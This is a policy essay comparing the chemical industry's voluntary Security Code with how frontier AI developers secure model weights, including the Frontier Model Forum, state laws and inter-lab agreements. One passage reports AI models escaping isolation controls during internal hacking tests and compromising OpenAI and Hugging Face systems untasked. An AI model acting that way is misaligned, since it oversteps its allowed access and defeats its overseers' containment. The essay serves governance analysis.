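Their example has three airlines. Baggage security would cost Airlines 1 and 2 85 each and Airline 3 200. Airline 3 is also the most likely to transfer a bag containing a bomb to the others. While it stays unprotected, security is worth at most 63 to each of the other two, so no airline invests. If an association or the government makes Airline 3 invest, security becomes worth 90 to each of the others, and both choose to invest.

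| Expected cost | No airline invests | All three invest |
|---|---|---|
| Airline 1 | 433 | 85 |
| Airline 2 | 433 | 85 |
| Airline 3 | 352 | 200 |

All three airlines gain, and Airlines 1 and 2 could profitably have paid Airline 3 to go first. Heal and Kunreuther show that, under certain assumptions, the smallest group that can tip the rest into investing in security consists of the firms that impose the most risk on others. That group is also the cheapest to persuade. A trade association that wanted to secure its whole industry would start with those firms.

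ACC members made most of the country's basic chemicals, so they may have been a large enough group to tip other manufacturers into protecting their plants. They probably could not have tipped everyone who held dangerous chemicals, because so much of the stock was at waterworks, farm suppliers and cold-storage warehouses. Tipping also requires that one firm's protection make the next firm's more worthwhile, and an attack on one chemical plant seldom damages another company's unless the plants stand side by side. A firm could still lose from an attack elsewhere through public anger, lawsuits or hasty new rules, but that risk may have been small. The smaller it is, the less a firm's decision to protect itself depends on what other firms do.

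An association can press outsiders more directly by having its members refuse to deal with them. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the International Air Transport Association could have told its members to reject bags from airlines that did not screen them, which might have made a law unnecessary. The model describes airlines better than any other industry, but even there the requirement to screen all checked bags for bombs came from a law, which Congress passed after September 2001.

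Chemical makers did put this pressure on distributors. All 16 firms in the 1995 study demanded more of their distributors than they had before Responsible Care, and a few had dropped those that fell short. Nash calls this "lead industry regulation", in which large companies set the rules for the businesses that trade with them. Customers were much harder to pressure this way, because a chlorine producer that turned away a careless waterworks would lose a sale, and the city would still need to disinfect its water.

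### Attackers who can choose

Terrorists choose their targets, but the basic model treats the chance of an attack as fixed, like the chance of a fire. Kunreuther and Heal compare terrorists to a burglar choosing among identical houses. If one of ten owners installs an alarm and puts up a sign, the burglar picks at random from the other nine houses, so each neighbour's chance of a burglary rises from one in ten to one in nine.

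A code that covers only part of a sector could shift risk to the plants outside it. If an attacker picks at random from 100 equally dangerous plants, 60 of which belong to ACC members, each plant has a 1 percent chance of being the target. If the code makes the 60 member plants plainly too difficult to attack, the attacker picks from the other 40, and the chance for each of those rises to 2.5 percent. The members are safer, but an attack somewhere in the sector is as likely as before.

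Diverting attackers to plants outside the code can still reduce harm if those plants threaten fewer people. A code that covered all of the most dangerous plants would therefore be worth having even if it deterred nobody. Protection may also persuade some attackers to give up. But the Department of Homeland Security's list of the most dangerous sites included some sewage works as well as chemical plants, so an attacker turned away by members' security measures would have had other large targets.

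Heal and Kunreuther add that diversion makes tipping easier, because as more firms protect themselves, the remaining ones become likelier targets and have more reason to act. This argument is sound for an airline that follows its competitors' security, but less convincing for a small town's waterworks, whose managers may not know that chemical companies have put up better fences and may not have the money to respond.

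Hidden protection can also benefit people who don't buy it. Kunreuther and Heal cite a study of LoJack, a hidden device that helps police find stolen cars. Because thieves cannot tell which cars have it, it makes stealing any car riskier. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of one more device was as much as 15 times its cost, but the buyer received less than a tenth of that benefit, so owners buy too few. The Security Code's outside check concentrated on fences, cameras and gates, which attackers can see. Visible measures protect the company that pays for them, but they are also the kind most likely to send an attacker elsewhere.

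### Victims outside the fence

In the model, L is the firm's own loss, and every victim is a firm that can choose whether to protect itself. A chlorine cloud, however, would mostly harm people who cannot make that choice.

The difference limits how strict a member-only code is likely to be. If the earlier numbers hold, but each loss of 1,000 to a firm also does 9,000 of harm to its neighbours and protection costs 300, then two unprotected firms can each expect to lose 280. Even if they trusted each other completely, they would agree not to buy protection. An association that weighed only its members' losses would therefore never require it, although the expected harm including the neighbours' is ten times as large, at 2,800 per firm, and far exceeds the cost of protection.

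This exaggerates the problem, because a company whose plant killed thousands of people would probably face ruinous lawsuits and public anger, and so lose much more than the value of the plant. But a company can lose no more than it owns, and a court might not hold it responsible for what terrorists did. In a revised version of their paper, Kunreuther and Heal note that making firms pay for the damage they cause would in theory give them the right incentive, but that tracing the cause of a loss can be slow and expensive. They conclude that harm to third parties may justify well-enforced regulation, such as building codes, because a collapsing building harms people besides its owner.

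A security expert was blunter in testimony to Congress that the Congressional Research Service quotes. The witness called it a fallacy to think that profit-seeking companies that make and ship gases toxic to breathe would ever "voluntarily provide a level of security that is appropriate" given the risk to society. "Ever" is too strong, since some members did far more than the code required. The claim is more persuasive as a prediction about a rule that many competing companies have to agree on. The ACC's code set no minimum level of protection and let each company decide what was enough, as one would expect if members had to agree to it and pay for it. The premise that the code is strict enough is therefore the weakest of the four for the plants the code covered.

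### What officials concluded

In October 2002 Tom Ridge, who soon became the first Secretary of Homeland Security, and EPA head Christine Todd Whitman wrote to the *Washington Post* that "voluntary efforts alone are not sufficient" to give the public the assurance it deserved. They praised the industry's work and said they would support a bipartisan law requiring all 15,000 sites with large stocks of dangerous chemicals to assess and reduce their vulnerabilities.

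The letter appeared before the code's first deadline for vulnerability assessments, so it could not have been based on how well members carried them out. The gap in coverage was already clear, however. Government Executive's *Bush not doing enough to protect chemical plants, critics contend* (2003) reports EPA officials' estimate that two-thirds of the sites with large amounts of toxic chemicals belonged to none of the associations with voluntary programmes. The code would not have covered those sites even if every member had complied fully. DHS had no power to require better security and lacked the money and staff to inspect plants.

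GAO reached the same conclusion in March 2003. It commended the industry but found that nobody knew how well prepared chemical sites were, partly because no agency was monitoring what companies did. EPA officials told GAO that this raised a question of accountability even for the associations' own members. GAO recommended that DHS and EPA draft a law requiring sites to assess their vulnerabilities and correct them where necessary. In a 2003 editorial, the trade magazine Chemical Processing congratulated the ACC and said that voluntary action had "drastically reduced the risks at many facilities", though there was little independent evidence of that so early. The magazine still concluded that the industry's associations could not secure every site by themselves.

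By June 2005 DHS had seen three years of results. Stephan told the Senate that voluntary efforts had brought considerable progress but that the government's patchwork of legal powers was inadequate. He estimated that 20 percent of the industry was outside any measurable voluntary programme. According to EHS Today, that figure referred to high-risk "capacity", so the number of plants is unclear. ENR's *Bush Administration Backs Tighter Security Rules for Chemical Plants* reports that he expected a risk-based plan to close the remaining gaps.

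GAO repeated its advice in January 2006. According to GAO, DHS could not ensure that dangerous sites were acting on security, because its officials could not enter most chemical plants without the owner's permission or order improvements. This would have been a problem even if every owner had joined an association, because the government would still have had to rely on the associations' own accounts of the results.

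Some companies and associations in the industry said the voluntary approach was working. One trade association representative told Congress that industry "does not need to be prodded by government mandates", and two of the 16 associations that GAO interviewed preferred to keep the existing partnership with DHS. Supporters pointed to the $2 billion that ACC members had spent, but this does not address the objection that most sites belonged to non-members.

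The ACC conceded that point, and Durbin cited it to the Senate as a reason for the federal standards he requested. Half of the 16 associations also favoured a law. Some wanted one federal rule because states were starting to write different ones.

The ACC also had a commercial reason to support a law, since its members were paying for security that some competitors could skip. Durbin quoted an expert who said the members deserved "a level playing field", and a chemical workers' union similarly told Congress that responsible companies should not be at an economic disadvantage. A member-only code can thus lead its members to support a law that covers the whole sector.

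### The best case for the code

The evidence does not support the claim that the code could have secured the whole sector. Its defenders have a stronger argument if they point out that the government offered nothing for most chemical plants at the time.

Members reported finishing every vulnerability assessment more than two years before Congress gave DHS authority over high-risk chemical sites. Stephan told the Senate in 2005 that two years earlier the department had lacked both the risk assessment tools it needed and a clear picture of what voluntary efforts had achieved. A regulator starting from nothing in 2002 would probably have needed years to reach as many plants.

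The companies' engineers also knew things the government did not, such as which vessels mattered and what would happen if someone damaged them. Under the code, companies used that knowledge without waiting for officials to acquire it.

Finally, the code gave lawmakers in New Jersey and elsewhere a working example. Durbin told the Senate that Maryland had passed a law mirroring it and that Baltimore accepted it as an alternative way to comply with the city's security ordinance. Ridge, who had called voluntary efforts insufficient, also called the code a "model program", which is consistent because a good programme can still leave most sites uncovered.

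The code may also have done harm by weakening the pressure for a law. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Chemical Security Heats Up* (2002), by early September 2002 the ACC, the American Petroleum Institute, the US Chamber of Commerce and other groups had signed a letter against Senator Corzine's chemical security bill, saying that they were already working with federal agencies to prepare for attacks. The bill failed, and for the next four years the government relied mainly on voluntary programmes. If the code helped cause that delay, it got ACC members to act sooner but left other plants without rules for longer.

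Nobody can show that the code delayed a federal law. The industry's letter also objected that the bill would give EPA extensive new powers and take responsibility away from the planned homeland security department, and the industry would probably have raised those objections without a code. Administration officials were calling for a law a month later, but Congress did not pass one until 2006.

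## What the code suggests for the security of frontier AI developers

Like members of the American Chemistry Council (ACC) in 2002, the companies that build the most capable AI models hold something that could do great harm in the wrong hands, and few outsiders know how well they guard it. They also have an association, the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes advice on good practice. Von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)* ends a history of the chemical code with lessons for AI standards, and the code's record supports some of those lessons better than others.

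### What there is to protect

The main danger at a chemical plant was a release, while for an AI developer it is mostly theft, above all of model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model. In *Securing Frontier AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues warn that a thief could use a stolen model for malicious purposes. The thief would need only enough computers to run the model, not the developer's data or training budget. The developer might not notice the theft, because the original would still be in place. Nobody could recall the copy, and the developer could not block dangerous requests to it or close suspicious accounts.

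Training methods are also worth stealing, because they could help a rival build the next model as well as run the present one. Thomas (2026) notes in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that details of training data and techniques are either proprietary or tacit knowledge held by insiders. An attacker might therefore do better to recruit an employee than to break into a computer.

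A developer can copy a model's capabilities without a break-in through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". In June 2026 the Forum's director told a House subcommittee that this transfers the teacher's capabilities but not its safeguards (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). A company could guard its weights perfectly and still lose much of their value to customers who collect enough answers to train their own models.

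Unlike chemical companies, AI developers also have to plan for attacks by their own products. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes how the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal tests of their hacking skills. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests. Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) reports that two researchers who had written a paper with staff from OpenAI and Anthropic said companies had often not deployed safeguards internally.

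In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research institute RAND, Nevo and the same co-authors defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop, from amateurs to intelligence services.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
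| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The Security Code had no scale of attackers like RAND's security levels, and each chemical company chose the attacker it planned for. With those levels, an association or a government could define one threat for all AI developers to plan for, as the federal regulator did for nuclear power stations.

### Six members and the labs beyond them

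Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Those six were still its only members when Meserole testified. Thomas wrote in April 2026 that every major frontier lab except Elon Musk's xAI was a member.

The Frontier Model Forum covers the leading American AI companies far better than the Security Code covered chemical sites. The code reached about 7 percent of the sites that had to file accident plans with EPA. But the Forum's members have promised much less. The Forum's *Membership* requires a company to be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, have a track record of safety, and commit to supporting the Forum's work for at least three years. To meet the safety requirement, a company must publish guidelines for managing risk, have review processes that could delay a model, and support outside evaluations. The criteria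 do not mention guarding model weights.

| | Security Code, 2002 | Frontier Model Forum, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 130 to 180 manufacturers | Six AI companies |
| Security duties of membership | Rank plants, assess them and make improvements by set dates | None specific to theft |
| Who decides how much security is enough | Each company | Each company |
| Outside check of security | One visit to confirm physical measures | Not a condition of membership |

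Requiring a track record should help with one problem that Responsible Care had. King and Lenox found that chemical firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, perhaps to improve their reputations by association. The Forum can turn such firms away, but this may exclude the careless labs that would benefit most from a binding rule.

More companies would qualify under the Frontier Model Forum's definition of the frontier than have joined. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Developers whose models trail the leaders by a few months, including some in China, could qualify, but no Chinese lab is a member.

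The Frontier Model Forum's members fund it, and each has a seat on its board. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its operating revenue for the 2025 financial year as $3 million, or $500,000 per member. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision, has a budget of $1.3 billion for more than 3,000 firms, by Thomas's figures, or about $430,000 per firm, although most brokers are far smaller than Google. The Forum's funding per member is therefore comparable, but it spends its money on guidance, research and meetings, while FINRA also examines firms and punishes them.

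### What the companies have promised

The early promises came through governments. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders. More than 15 had signed by July 2024, and 16 companies made commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *Voluntary Industry Commitments*, a web encyclopedia entry. The Seoul group was wider than the Forum and included xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. According to the entry, no company had fully complied, and competition might lead some to abandon their promises.

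The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and 5 technical reports up to the end of July 2026. Only one, the July 2024 brief *Foundational Security Practices*, is about the general security of developers. The annual report describes that brief as a baseline account of how firms approached security at the time, which makes it closer to the ACC's guidelines of October 2001 than to its code of June 2002.

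Later work has mostly dealt with particular threats:

- Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) concerns what criminals might do with a model, not how to stop them from stealing it.
- A brief from February 2026 covers distillation.
- Guidance from June 2026 covers AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's copy of the testimony, suggests that in high-risk uses no single agent should have access to private data, read untrusted material and communicate with the outside world all at once.
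- A proposal from November 2026 grades jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it rates how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum also signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have since exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The ACC opened its threat centre to any chemical business, but the Forum's channel is for members, so a warning shared there may never reach xAI or a smaller lab.

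The companies' own safety frameworks contain more specific security commitments. In May 2025 Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had tightened security around its model weights. Under its policy at the time, the new standard was meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists and most insiders, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic was more candid than the Security Code required, because outsiders could read which attackers it did not claim to stop. But like each chemical company, it had still chosen which threats to defend against.

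A company can also withdraw its own promise. Thomas reports that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee on releasing new models in early 2026, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He adds that OpenAI cut the time it spent testing models before release. Neither change concerned the theft of weights, but competition puts the same pressure on security, which also costs money and slows researchers down. Anthropic's explanation suggests that it might have kept the guarantee if its rivals had matched it. In Kunreuther and Heal's model of interdependent security, an association can achieve the most in this situation, because it only has to assure each firm that the others will act.

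Voluntary promises may matter in court even if no association enforces them. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that industry practice can become the standard in negligence lawsuits, so a lab that falls below it risks paying damages. The ACC's guide disclaimed any such standard, and AI companies' lawyers could do the same.

### Who could judge whether it is enough

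GAO's main objection to the Security Code was that no outsider judged whether a plant's protection was adequate. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly objects that AI companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous "and how much protection is enough". It proposes that federal agencies and national laboratories define hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each, and that independent examiners work inside the companies.

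The Security Code's verifiers would be little use for checking an AI lab's security. A fire captain could see that a chemical plant had built its fence, but most of an AI lab's defences are software settings, access rules and habits. A visitor who confirmed that the server room has a lock would learn almost nothing about whether a foreign intelligence service could get in through an engineer's laptop.

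The test that the security specialist Sal DePasquale described for chemical plants does carry over. He compared the time that barriers would hold up an attacker with the time that help would need to arrive. Weights are large files, so a lab can slow a thief by limiting how fast data can leave its network, one of the measures that Anthropic announced in 2025. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2 million megabytes, and the network lets out at most 5 megabytes a second:

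2,000,000 ÷ 5 = 400,000 seconds, or about 4.6 days

The limit works if the security team usually detects and stops an intruder within two days, but fails if that takes a week. The calculation also leaves out thieves who compress the file or carry it out on a drive. An expert would learn more by trying to smuggle out a dummy file than by checking that the limit exists.

Some outsiders already run tests of this kind on misuse, a related problem. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI measured how much it would cost an attacker to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two held up and two broke cheaply. One of the weak models came from a member of the Forum and the other from xAI, so membership did not guarantee strong safeguards (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026)). The test did not cover theft, and four models are too few to compare members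 with non-members, but it measured results, which the Security Code's verification never did. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use, which avoids the objection that nobody can meet it.

Self-regulation is limited without independent assessors. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI models while they are running, rather than during training, under four scenarios. Industry self-regulation is the weakest scenario and the only one that blocks any of the mechanisms outright. The three it blocks all need a trusted outsider to certify something. An industry group could earn better ratings by setting up accredited laboratories or independent auditors, according to the paper. The chemical distributors came close to this by having one contractor audit every member, but the auditors checked for required practices and did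 not judge whether the defences would work.

The ACC limited its verifiers for two reasons: secrecy and a shortage of experts. Secrecy applies at least as strongly to AI, since a report on a lab's weak points would itself be worth stealing. That is a reason to use only a few examiners with security clearances, but it doesn't justify having none. The shortage of experts is a much weaker reason in AI because there are so few developers to examine. By mid-2005, federal teams had visited 38 chemical facilities, a tiny fraction of the thousands that held dangerous chemicals. The same number of visits would be enough to examine each of the Forum's six members and xAI five times.

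### Law that reaches every developer

By December 2026 several laws applied to AI developers whether or not they belonged to anything.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyber attack. A code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to comply. Each signatory must name the attackers that its security should stop, including insiders as well as outsiders who do not work for a state. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. Meta, a Forum member, refused, while xAI, which is outside the Forum, signed the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Coast Guard similarly accepted the ACC's code as one way for port sites to comply.

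California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies its main duties to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than a set amount of computing to train a model. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against theft, and they must report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and due to take effect at the start of 2027, has similar duties and a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.

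Unlike the Security Code, these state laws apply to large developers whether or not they belong to an association, but like the Code, they set no minimum security standard. A developer can be penalized under SB 53 for breaking its own framework, but it still decides what the framework promises. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. Anthropic, for example, was valued at $1.3 trillion at its stock market debut in November 2026, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

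Federal policy was still largely voluntary in mid-2026. Legis1 reports that President Trump signed an executive order around the start of June setting up a voluntary framework for government access to frontier models, and that Democrats called the approach dangerously insufficient. Several companies had also agreed to let the government review models before release. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the country should not accept AI outputs on faith in institutions when it could ask for verifiable evidence.

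Stricter proposals followed in November. Hashim and colleagues describe a California plan that would provide for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in labs. They also describe the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would set a federal minimum for AI rules. Neither had become law. The monitors would fill the role that Coast Guard inspectors played at port sites.

### Hosts, contractors and published weights

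A law or code that covers only developers can miss others who handle the same models. Developers often run their models on other companies' computers, and contractors may have access to their systems. The Forum includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which operate large cloud services, but many smaller hosts are outside it. Chemical makers had a similar problem with the railways, which one company told GAO followed lower security standards than the plants they served. OpenAI's October paper asks governments to require security from developers, users, the services that run models and the businesses that build on them.

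Other technology companies have formed their own groups. In July 2026, after the breach by OpenAI's agents, the chipmaker Nvidia led more than 30 companies in forming an Open Secure AI Alliance. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not members (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*). Microsoft was, which puts it in both camps (Sweezy, 2026, *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*). The alliance builds open tools for defence and, by these accounts, does not set rules for guarding model weights.

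Companies that publish their model weights are a different kind of outsider because they have no secret to guard after release. A few days before the alliance began, while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter supporting open weights. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) reports that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model.

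Open models limit what security can achieve, because a thief who steals a closed model gains only its lead over the best model anyone can download. If that lead is six months, good security delays the spread of the closed model's abilities by about six months. The delay can still be valuable. OpenAI describes the present as a brief window in which defenders can use the strongest models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tools.

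### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The AI industry looks better suited to a member-only code than the chemical industry in one respect, because a few firms hold most of the capability. Von Knebel likewise suggests that AI standards should concentrate on the most influential labs instead of seeking wide participation. He attributes Responsible Care's success to bringing in a large majority of companies. Its members did account for a large majority of output, but about nine in ten of the companies in King and Lenox's sample were not members. The chemical record therefore supports his advice more strongly than he claims. The ACC's weakness was that its customers held most of the dangerous stock, whereas AI developers mostly keep their weights themselves or with a large cloud company.

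Cost is also less of an obstacle for frontier AI developers. Small chemical firms had good reason to complain about the price of guards and safety managers, but frontier models cost billions of dollars in computing, as Thomas points out, so the cost of complying with rules is unlikely to keep anyone out.

The comparison is much less encouraging when it comes to the effect of a single failure. Chemical plants threaten the people around them, so every plant that a company secures protects its own neighbours, even if an attacker then goes elsewhere. Stolen weights work anywhere. If several labs have comparable models, a thief needs to rob only the least careful of them. The chance that at least one lab loses its weights is

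1 − (chance that lab 1 keeps them) × (chance that lab 2 keeps them) × … 

In a hypothetical case with seven labs, each of the six members has a 2 percent chance of a theft in a given year, and the one outsider has a 20 percent chance.

| Case | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| As described | 29% |
| The six members become perfectly secure | 20% |
| The outsider becomes as secure as the members | 13% |

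Bringing the one outsider into the code would reduce the risk of theft more than making the six members' security perfect. This calculation assumes that thefts are independent and that the models are equally valuable. The theft of the outsider's model would matter less if that model were far behind, but the risk of theft would be higher than 20 percent if attackers turned to the outsider because the members were better protected. A code that covered six of the seven leading labs could therefore still leave most of the risk.

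The people whom a stolen model might harm would also have no vote on how strict the code should be. Chemical makers also stood to lose less than their neighbours, though an explosion would at least destroy the company's own plant. A developer whose model was stolen could still use it and would lose only part of its lead, while someone on another continent might suffer the attack. Thomas doubts that lawsuits would close this gap between the developer's losses and other people's, because a lab that caused a catastrophe would owe more than it could pay and will discount that risk in advance. Von Knebel thinks liability might be particularly effective for AI.

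He also reads the history of Responsible Care as a reason to start early with fairly weak standards and tighten them later, since the programme kept changing and weak rules did not seem to become fixed. Responsible Care as a whole did add outside checks, but the Security Code shows that weak standards can last. It began without a minimum level of protection and still has none more than twenty years later, and the 2021 revision made outside review optional. He quotes an ACC official's view that such a programme needs a review every five to seven years, and warns that AI standards would become outdated sooner. That warning looks right, since the best AI models of one year can become ordinary the next, and the ACC took almost two decades to rewrite its Security Code.

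Von Knebel also hopes that a particularly responsible lab could pass on good habits to the rest. DuPont was such a company in the chemical industry, but its example did not raise what the code required of others. He also mentions a risk that applies to any law giving credit to members of a private programme. One study he quotes found that plants in Responsible Care received fewer, and possibly more lenient, government inspections than other plants.

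Industry bodies have done better in some other fields. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) found them central to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. In both industries a regulator can also stop operations, and the nuclear body has at times passed its private findings to that regulator. The Forum has no comparable partner in the United States. It also works among rivals who find it hard to cooperate. An article in City Journal describes the AI industry as wired for competition. It urges companies to collaborate on self-regulation, partly because effective self-regulation reduces the threat of outside rules, a motive the ACC's leaders shared in 1985.

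### A law or an agreement between labs

In the autumn of 2026 two Forum members, Anthropic and OpenAI, proposed different ways to keep competition between labs from getting ahead of safety. Neither proposal is mainly about theft, but both bear on who sets binding rules for whom.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asks Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and to give the government power to block dangerous training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He had given his reason in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which warned of a commercial "race to the bottom". His earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), also called for strong security standards to protect model weights. The plan resembles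 the ACC's position in 2005, when members who were already paying for security asked Congress to make their competitors do the same.

Amodei's call for regulation has met similar suspicion. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that it was received coolly outside Anthropic. In September Amodei had already acknowledged that such calls got Anthropic accused of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, agreed that competition was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. The objection has some merit, since a leader can gain from rules that slow everyone. But it concerns who should write the law, and is no reason to prefer a voluntary code, which the leading companies would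 control even more.

OpenAI's October paper gives the labs a larger role. It would combine collective action among labs with government interventions that change companies' incentives, make monitoring and coordination easier, and encourage international cooperation. The paper promises to follow soon with concrete proposals on pacing. The labs could, for example, agree on a capability limit that none would pass without adequate safeguards.

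Labs that agreed on such a limit would need a common measure of capability, and any single measure is likely to miss part of what a model can do. The ACC's index for ranking plants had a milder version of this problem, since its severity score stopped rising at 100,000 people. But that index mostly set the order of the work. If a score determined when a lab had to stop, errors would do much more harm and companies would have a stronger reason to exploit them.

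The Security Code's history points to two further problems with agreed limits. Someone has to decide whether a lab's safeguards are adequate, and under the chemical code nobody outside the company did. The agreement would also bind only those who signed it. If a signatory stopped at a limit and someone then stole its best model, the thief would have the model's capabilities and would not be bound by the agreement. Limits between labs therefore make it more important to secure model weights.

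Competitors who agree to hold back may also break antitrust law. The ACC worried about this when it considered telling members which carriers to hire, and Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what AI companies may share. Thomas proposes turning the Forum into a body like FINRA. Congress would require every developer above a certain size to join, and a new federal agency would approve the rules and could overrule the Forum's decisions. The Forum's board would include independent directors as well as directors from the companies. Labs could then set common standards without fear of antitrust suits, and no lab could escape the standards by resigning.

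Thomas estimates that such a body would have perhaps a dozen members, each with great political influence. He accepts that this concentrates power and that the companies might capture their regulator, and he relies on independent directors, whistleblower protections and a willing agency to prevent capture. His plan would bring in xAI, the only major lab he names as being outside the Forum. Congress could also make membership a condition of selling to Americans, but it could not send examiners into a lab in Beijing or withdraw a model that anyone can already download.
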